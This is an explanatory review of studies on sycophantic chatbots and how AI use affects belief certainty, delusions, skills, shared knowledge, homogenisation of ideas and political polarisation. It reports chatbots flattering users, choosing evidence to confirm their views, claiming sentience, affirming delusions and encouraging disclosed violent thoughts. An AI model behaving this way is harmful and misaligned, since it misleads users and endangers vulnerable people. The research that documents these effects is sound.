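Ibrahim and colleagues studied the effects of repeated conversations. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic or neutral AI system every other day or used none. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic one became less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. But they spent no less time with others, were no more certain of their views and did not rate themselves further above the average person. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether people would eventually lose friends.

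### More certain, no nearer the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot's constant agreement can mislead even a perfect reasoner, someone who updates her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 50% chance that coffee grounds help tomatoes. If they help, 80% of people who try them will report a better crop. If they don't, 50% will still report one, by luck. The grounds don't in fact help, so an honest chatbot gives her ten typical reports, five good and five bad, and her belief correctly falls to about 10%. But suppose she mentions that she suspects the grounds work, and the chatbot chooses reports to match, eight good and two bad. Her belief then rises to 87%, and to 98% after twenty reports in the same proportion.

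All of those reports could be genuine, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose the reports without regard to her opinion.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Suppose people start with the same evidence, which gives each hypothesis *h* probability *p*(*h*). Each person names a hypothesis *h*\*, chosen with probability *p*(*h*\*), and the chatbot then draws its evidence *d* from *p*(*d*|*h*\*), the distribution that would hold if *h*\* were true. Across all these people, each kind of evidence appears exactly as often as they initially expected, so their average belief in each hypothesis stays at *p*(*h*), however long they chat.

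But individuals do change. If 50 of 100 gardeners mention to the chatbot the theory that coffee grounds work, and the other 50 mention the opposite theory, the first group becomes nearly sure that the grounds work and the second nearly sure that they don't. The average stays at 50%, so it doesn't show this split. A wider spread like this could matter a great deal for rare extremes such as readiness for violence, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

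United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a second model of an ideal reasoner, in which the belief itself also grows. After each round of praise, the user proposes a bolder version of the idea, and the chatbot endorses that too.

To test their theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was "three even numbers", but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over two more rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave further examples, and participants revised their guesses and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Someone who had guessed "increases by two" would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits that guess. An example like 2, 8, 14 would show them the guess was wrong, because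 it fits the rule but doesn't increase by two.

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on examples (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and they too became more confident. A fifth group, whose chatbot was told to make them feel clever, found the rule 11.8% of the time, so praise alone did no more harm than the default. People probably did badly because of the examples the chatbot chose. GPT-5.1 may have chosen poor examples for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user, since 8, 10, 12 is also the most natural way to continue the series.

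Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The difference in discovery between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance. The random group had the most dropouts, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, though that is too few to explain a fivefold difference. The task also took about five minutes and paid $1.10, and someone who has believed for years that a vaccine injured her child may respond quite differently to an example that contradicts her belief.

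Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants on issues people care about: gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some chatbots were told to validate the participant's view and others to question it, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Agreement made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreement had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeing chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeing one was highly biased.

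The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The one-sided facts accounted for the more extreme attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits both the number puzzle and the persuasion experiments, in which factual claims produced much of the effect. A chatbot could therefore stop validating its users and remain just as misleading.

### Compared with no advice at all

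Most of these comparisons are between an agreeable adviser and a better one. For someone with nobody else to ask, the relevant comparison is between consulting a chatbot and deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and got a result few experts had expected.

The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest money or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

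The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their average decisions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the chat narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

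With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and people's views barely moved closer together. But it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without any chat.

The most likely explanation is that 38% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the user, and some were new to people. Its advice also made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. People may also discount flattery, as an employer does when reading a reference letter. If the gardener knew that her chatbot always chose reports to suit her, she would learn nothing from ten glowing reports, and her confidence would stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths's reasoner goes wrong because she trusts the chatbot to sample fairly.

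These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because an ordinary chatbot can be a worse adviser than an honest critic but still better than no adviser. Rathje and colleagues' political experiments are similarly reassuring, since, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, standard models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. But most of the thirty tasks were unfamiliar economic choices, in which people had little pride or history at stake, and three-minute chats cannot show the effects of hundreds of hours of use.

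Cheng and colleagues fear that the market will make chatbots more sycophantic because users prefer them that way. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, but this bias showed no upward trend since 2024. Their participants also found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

Making a chatbot less agreeable may be difficult commercially. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version. But when 200 people each discussed policy with one of four versions, the accurate version got lower ratings for respectfulness and satisfaction than the other three, and the flattering versions scored no better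 than the default. In Ibrahim and colleagues' final study, people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company may therefore gain little by adding flattery to today's models, yet lose customers by removing it.

### Delusions

Averages over thousands of volunteers reveal little about the few people who talk to a chatbot all night. Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described users who, during long and intense use, developed delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't shift. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three recurring themes: people believe that they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths about reality, that the AI is conscious or divine, or that it returns their love. Most cases begin with everyday use, and the beliefs gradually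 grow stranger as the chatbot affirms each one.

The press calls this "AI psychosis", a label that clinicians dispute. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disordered thinking as well as delusions, and these are uncommon in the reports, so some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions". The label also implies that the AI caused the illness. Au Yeung and colleagues add that existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, with the chatbot as one source of stress among others, and that a fashionable name could add to stigma or draw attention away from other harms, such as mania and eating disorders.

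There is also a case for a separate diagnosis. It might prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots, give researchers common criteria and put pressure on companies. The illness may also be unusual in form. Patients have long had delusions about machines, but it is new for a machine to help develop a delusion through conversation. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question of a diagnosis open and use the term "AI-associated psychosis", which describes a link without implying that AI is the cause.

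The best-known estimate of the problem's scale comes from OpenAI, which reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 560,000 people a week. No outsider has validated the figure, and it cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some of these users would have been unwell anyway, and mania itself can make people write for hours at night. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear in similar people who don't use one.

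Case reports have the opposite weakness. They describe individuals in detail, but dramatic cases are most likely to reach a newspaper or medical journal, and nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no harm. Au Yeung and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time, which could at least show whether the delusions or the heavy use came first.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) took the closest look at the conversations themselves in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. An AI system labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users'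 messages.

Conversations tended to continue for much longer after the user or the chatbot declared romantic interest or friendship. These declarations may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in the conversation may be more likely to exchange them. The logs show how a delusional spiral unfolds, but the researchers kept only logs with evidence of delusions, so the data can't show how often an agreeable conversation leads to one.

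### Violence

Moore and colleagues also found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. This is a serious failure of the product, but the figure comes from 19 people selected because something had gone wrong, and it measures what chatbots wrote, not what anyone did afterwards.

One of the 19 users believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that it was therefore necessary to kill the company's employees. Moore and colleagues mention no attack in their summary of the case. The user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

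Claims that chatbots have driven people to harm themselves or others remain largely unproven. In November 2025 two American legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that its product had caused dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month 42 state attorneys general told chatbot developers to introduce safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Moore and colleagues write only that some chatbots "may" have led users to violence.

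A transcript in which a chatbot endorses a violent plan would be strong evidence that the chatbot failed to discourage the plan. It would be weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the person to turn to violence, because the person may already have decided to act before the conversation. A log that began months earlier, before the person had any violent thoughts, would be better evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to them.

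### From a private belief to a shared one

Au Yeung and colleagues call the agreeing chatbot an "echo chamber of one", in which the chatbot and its user influence each other turn by turn. This could make it better than an online group at strengthening a particular person's belief. It is available at any hour and can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely, whereas members of a group get bored, quarrel and sometimes advise one another to see a doctor.

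The group is better able to act collectively. Its members can see how many others share their belief, which people in threshold models need to know before they join in. They can also agree on a place and a date. A thousand people whose chatbots have each confirmed a belief in a different secret truth lack both advantages. They may not know the others exist, and if they met, each might think the others were deluded.

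Private beliefs could still converge if similar models steer many users towards similar ideas. The recurring themes of awakening and machine consciousness make this conceivable, though people had religious and technological delusions long before chatbots existed. Users who share a theme could then find one another online and provide the encouragement and numbers that a chatbot can't.

Moore and colleagues' logs contain two hints of how this might start. One user, after conversations about drugs, mathematics and physics, tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. It is unclear from the published summary whether anyone joined. Another user had the chatbot write a ritual message that preserved its personality, then repeatedly pasted the message into new conversations to bring the same character back. Anyone could copy such a message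 into their own chatbot and meet much the same character, which would give strangers something in common to believe in.

Many of these logs came from members of the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They shared their conversations so that researchers could study what had gone wrong.

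## Does relying on AI weaken independent thought and make people think alike?

Many people use chatbots to save mental effort. Experiments show that people often accept an AI system's wrong answers, and that students who let AI do their exercises tend to learn less. It is much less certain that these habits will reduce what a whole society knows or narrow its range of ideas. Much of the argument for this is based on mathematical models.

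### Using a tool and taking its word

Cognitive offloading can be careful or careless. One bookkeeper adds up a column with a spreadsheet, notices that the total is far too high and finds a misplaced decimal point, while another copies the total straight into the accounts. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "offloading" only for cases where people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They use "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny.

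Their experiments used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, suppose a pen and a notebook cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions of this kind. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

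People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People who could consult a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot made the mistake that people tend to make on these questions, and people working alone got 54% of them wrong, so many of those who followed it might have gone wrong without it. Shaw and Nave also recorded only participants' answers, so they couldn't distinguish someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from someone who copied the number.

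If the chatbot was right on half the questions, people with access to it scored about 51% overall, slightly better than those who worked alone, so consulting it wasn't foolish. But their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for the others. Access therefore raised confidence about twice as much as accuracy.

People may even choose a source they know is less reliable than their own thinking. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) describes this choice as comparing the expected benefit of each option minus the effort it takes. Suppose a right answer is worth £10 to a woman who would be right 90% of the time if she thought it through, and she would pay £2 to avoid that effort. A chatbot is right 80% of the time, and asking it takes no effort. Thinking is worth 0.9 × £10 − £2 = £7 and asking is worth 0.8 × £10 = £8, so she asks. If a right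 answer were worth £30, thinking would be worth £25 and asking £24, so she would think for herself.

The third experiment fits this account. Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without money or feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong advice. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that structured puzzles demonstrate the effect cleanly but don't show how people use AI in ordinary life, and that using AI is often rational.

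### What happens to people's skills

Someone who regularly lets AI do the work may also lose the ability to do it, or never acquire it. Many papers on this concern cite a 2025 experiment in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. People who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote unaided, and most of them couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later wrote without AI, they did worse than participants who had never used it.

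In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider this weak evidence. The study was small and short, nobody has shown that the effect lasts, and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means that thinking has suffered. The brain recordings are also roughly what one would expect from an easier task, and using an ability less during a task doesn't mean that the ability has declined.

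Larger experiments have measured performance directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a series of fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The team then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

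But the team had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept many of them in the AI group, because GPT-5 could solve the problems for them. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, tested everyone's ability beforehand instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% versus 77%). In both experiments, people who had used the AI also skipped more of the final problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as giving up sooner. In the second experiment, though, this difference could have been due to chance.

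How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test of ability. Still, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports something similar for logic puzzles. When help was easier to get, people used more of it, and those who asked for it did worse once it was taken away.

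Other experiments have found no harm, or a benefit. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, brings together randomised trials that tested people without AI afterwards, including these:

| Learners | How they could use AI | Result without AI, compared with people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school maths students | GPT-4, no restrictions | 17% lower exam scores |
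| Students in the same trial | GPT-4, hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| Software engineers learning a new code library | AI assistant | 17% lower quiz scores |
| 120 students | Chatbot, no restrictions | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 117 people writing essays | ChatGPT support | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| 211 undergraduates studying a new topic | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

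In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), supervised students read about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI, then took a test without help. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later the gain was smaller. It lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, in which people did better with AI but showed no detectable gain or loss of skill afterwards.

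AI seems to help learning when people still do the difficult part themselves, and to harm it when they don't. Fan calls this a strong candidate explanation, but not an established one. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help, but they can't randomly assign how hard someone thinks.

Most of these trials also measure a failure to learn something new. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. The best-known case, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews, concerns doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and their patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per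 examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

Longer studies of students are more worrying but can't establish causes as firmly. Strömberg and colleagues analysed 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, homework scores were 18% higher six months after students began using AI, and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But scores on monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. Entrance exam results fell by between 18% and 24%, and the full decline took about two years to appear.

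If AI caused these declines, week-long experiments have missed most of the damage. But students reported their own start dates for AI use, and the analysis assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have developed in the same way. That is doubtful if students who were already losing interest in school turned to AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing different types of problem on an online learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Fan reports that their results on such material fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. A general decline in ability would not explain the rise, so some students were probably using AI to answer the unsupervised tests.

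Fan concludes that none of this evidence supports a claim about whole populations, in either direction. The evidence also concerns mathematics, programming and other school or professional subjects. A student who never learned to add fractions because GPT-5 did it for her may still be able to spot a dubious claim about an election, but these trials didn't test that.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

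Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider what would happen if whole communities learned less because AI advised them well. Their mathematical model, applied to medicine, has these steps:

1. A good decision combines general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to understand a disease and also find out what is wrong with this patient.
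2. The same effort produces both. By working through a difficult case, the doctor helps her patient and adds a little to what medicine knows.
3. She bears the whole cost of the effort but considers only her own decision, because her contribution to medicine is too small to benefit her noticeably.
4. AI gives her advice on the particular case. The better the advice, the less she gains from working the case out herself, and the less effort she makes.
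5. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. When doctors make less effort to renew it, it shrinks.
6. Details about a patient are less useful to a doctor who understands less medicine. The next group of doctors therefore has even less reason to make an effort.

The model treats shared knowledge as an estimate with precision *X*. Effort adds *N* to this precision, and *C* measures how much the world changes. The precision in the next period, *X*′, satisfies 1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *N*) + *C*. If *X* and *N* are both 1 and *C* is 0.5, then *X*′ is also 1, and knowledge holds steady. If AI then halves *N*, precision drops to 0.86 in the next period. It would eventually settle at about 0.78 if effort stayed at that level, but step 6 means that effort falls further.

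Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward, which economists call elasticity. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for additional effort leads people to put in 34% less effort (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

When very little shared knowledge remains, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter of its previous level. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge shrinks towards zero. An elasticity of 4 separates these two outcomes.

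Below that line, better AI reduces shared knowledge but can't trap a community at zero shared knowledge. Above it, a community that starts with too little knowledge will collapse, and once the AI's advice passes a certain precision, every community will collapse. People's welfare rises with the AI's precision up to a point and then falls. With an elasticity of 5 and a very large community, welfare peaks at about 83% of the precision that guarantees collapse, so a government aiming for that peak would have little room for error.

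The elasticity is therefore crucial, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume its value without measuring it. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning because they need licences and can be sued, while someone who only wants her printer to work may stop learning about printers once a chatbot can help.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist, and mention models in mathematics and weather prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge. A collapse is still possible in that version, but it leaves some knowledge behind. AI might also help people share what they learn, for example by turning an engineer's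 quick repair into a guide that others can follow. If AI added enough in these ways, improving it would increase shared knowledge even while people made less effort.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each group of identical people makes its decisions and disappears, so older doctors never train younger ones. Robbins argues that including older people would change the model's main results about stability.

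The evidence most relevant to the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

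This fits step 4, since a programmer who solves a bug in a private chat leaves nothing for the next person to find. But the number of questions is a poor measure of knowledge. If the site had already answered most of the missing questions, little was lost. Programmers may also have moved their discussions to company websites and private groups, where researchers can't count them.

A sharper test of the model is whether AI advice gets worse in the fields where people rely on it most. If shared knowledge is shrinking, this should eventually happen, because AI learns from that knowledge. Audits suggest that chatbots' answers about news and elections have been getting better, but they don't cover the professional knowledge in the model, and the predicted decline could take many years.

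One possible response, according to an MIT Stone Center summary of the paper, is to temporarily ban AI that gives such personal advice, then permanently limit its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company wants to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others were keeping to it. They prefer the model's other remedy, making it easier for people to pool what they know.

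### Better stories that resemble each other

AI could also reduce the variety in what people write and think, even if they know as much as before. In an early and influential 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser compared short stories that people wrote with and without ideas from AI. The AI's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten possible plots and writers working alone are equally likely to choose any of them. Two writers will then pick the same plot 10% of the time. If they instead all use plots suggested by an AI system that offers one plot half the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the chance of a match rises to 0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)², or about 28%. Their stories become more alike, though each writer may still have made a sensible choice if the favoured plot is a good one.

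Studies outside fiction have found similar results. Acemoglu and colleagues report that essays written with ChatGPT in Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment resembled one another more closely. Ghafouri cites a study of people paid to do small online tasks, in which those who used language models produced more uniform text than those who wrote unaided. Using several models may not restore much variety, because three models' errors were strongly correlated in Spiro's forecasting study.

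Sourati and colleagues fear that the narrowing will extend from expression to thought. According to Baxter's *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts*, they expect models to reinforce the dominant perspectives of rich Western countries, because these perspectives are common in the training data, and to marginalise others. Baxter presents this as a hypothesis. The experiments show that AI makes people's ideas for a given task more alike, but they do not show that people have come to see the world in the same way.

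Less variety does no harm if everyone converges on the right answer, such as when AI leads every parent to give the same correct dose of paracetamol. Variety is more valuable when nobody knows the best answer, as when ten towns are each looking for a way to prevent floods. If all ten ask the same chatbot and build the same barrier, they learn only whether that barrier works.

Ghafouri argues that homogenisation could even help people to innovate. AI explains specialised knowledge in a common style, which makes ideas within a field more uniform but easier for outsiders to understand and combine. A biologist might use a method from economics that she could never have understood from the original papers. Ghafouri expects this benefit only if people question and rework what AI gives them, which many participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments did not do. But those participants were solving puzzles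 for small sums, and a researcher hoping to discover something has more reason to make that effort.

### When people and models learn from each other

A writing assistant can influence users' opinions just by suggesting how to finish their sentences. For example, a student is writing about whether her town should ban cars from its centre. Whenever she pauses, the assistant suggests the rest of her sentence, usually in favour of the ban. She accepts many of the suggestions to save time and ends up with a case for the ban that she might not have made alone. She may come to believe it as she rereads it.

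Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that writing with AI can shift people's opinions. People in the persuasion experiments knew that someone was trying to change their minds, but a user who thinks of the assistant as a faster way to type has less reason to be on guard.

People and AI systems can amplify each other's biases. In a 2024 study, Glickman and Sharot found that a model that learns from slightly biased human judgements can exaggerate the bias, and that people who then use the model can become more biased than they were at the start. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, note that the evidence for such loops comes mostly from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. People rarely have strong views about such images, so they may adopt a machine's bias more readily there than on a question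 they care about.

Qiu and colleagues propose that feedback loops between people and AI could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their model, an AI system and a group of people estimate the same quantity, such as the depth of a lake. Each person keeps taking measurements, tells the AI her current estimate and receives a summary of everyone's beliefs. She treats the summary as new evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion. The AI then treats her next report as new evidence, although its summary influenced that report, so both count the same measurements repeatedly.

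Suppose there are *n* people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each round trip through the AI then multiplies the influence of old evidence by *nab*:

| People | Each weight | Multiplier per round trip | Influence of the old evidence after ten round trips |
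|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 times the original |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 times the original |

In the first row, old evidence fades and new measurements gradually lead everyone to the truth. In the second, confidence in the early measurements grows so quickly that new ones can't correct them, and the group locks in its belief even though each person trusts the AI only about a ninth as much as herself.

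Such a group provably won't settle on exactly the right depth, but it may come close, since the average of 100 people's early measurements may be quite accurate. The greater danger is an error that those measurements share, such as one caused by a faulty measuring line, because better equipment would arrive too late to change anyone's mind. People might also avoid getting stuck on a wrong answer if they realised that the AI was partly repeating their own views, or if they checked facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

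Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see all their opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on each of four topics from an online debating forum, including whether population decline is good for young people. However, the same small language model played all the people and the authority, whereas real people differ more from one another and some would stop listening to the authority.

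For evidence from real users, the team analysed a year of messages that 167,062 people sent through a website offering access to ChatGPT. If the hypothesis was right, the variety of ideas in these messages should have fallen over time, and faster after OpenAI introduced a version trained on newer human data. The team focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. The variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5.

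The second prediction had more support. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version arrived. In a separate analysis of the heaviest 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

These messages show what people asked a chatbot about, not what they believed. A woman who used to ask it about abortion, immigration and the afterlife might now use it only to draft letters about a school board election. Her messages would contain fewer moral and political ideas even if her opinions had not changed.

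### Growing alike and growing apart

Even as people within groups grow more alike, the groups can drift apart. Suppose half of a town uses one chatbot and half uses another, and people rate a proposed bypass from 0 to 100:

| | Average rating, first group | Average rating, second group | Standard deviation within each group | Standard deviation for the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 55 | 20 | 20.6 |
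| After | 35 | 65 | 10 | 18.0 |

The gap between the groups has tripled, but a researcher who looked only at the whole town would find slightly less variety than before and might miss the split.

How AI companies train their models could affect whether a society converges or splits into groups. Qiu and colleagues point out that current models learn mostly from the pooled preferences of all their users, which favours one large echo chamber, while adapting a model to each person would create many small ones. Personalisation would not remove the problem, because beliefs in the paper's model can lock in with any number of participants. People would instead get stuck on different beliefs, like the gardeners whose chatbots each confirmed a different theory about coffee grounds.

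Measurements of homogenisation mostly concern style, plots and topics, so they don't settle whether AI is pushing people's beliefs apart. Two neighbours can use the same chatbot to write to the council in the same polite style, one demanding a bypass and the other opposing it. To find out whether AI is dividing them, researchers would have to track what each believes over time, along with which AI systems they use and what else they read.

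Separate AI systems can also help people learn. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back. Local systems, which train on data from nearby people or on a particular topic, reliably improve learning in the model. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one question. A fishing village might therefore do better with an AI system trained on local catches and tides than with one that gives every coast the same advice.

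## Does AI push political opponents further apart?

Social media companies used AI to choose what people read for years before chatbots became popular, so the best field evidence on polarisation comes from studies of their feeds. A feed algorithm predicts which posts a user will click on, share or linger over, and puts those near the top. In experiments, changing this order shifted Americans' feelings about the other party by only about two points on a 100-point scale. Short conversations with chatbots have produced somewhat larger changes, mostly towards less hostility, but in the one experiment with a follow-up a month later, nearly all of the effect had disappeared.

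### Hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party more. (*Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.) The team ran the experiment on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American election campaign, without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model before displaying it. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team counted posts with at least four of these features as hostile, and they made up about 11% of the average feed.

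Participants saw their usual feed for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, while control groups saw X's usual order. The 1,256 people who finished rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

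Both results are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first, 0.15 to 4.06, only just excludes zero. But the two changes had opposite effects, as one would expect if hostile posts cause dislike. Three-quarters of participants also said they had noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. This makes the effects sound larger than they are, because that rise has been slow, and the team measured feelings only up to the day after the experiment. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

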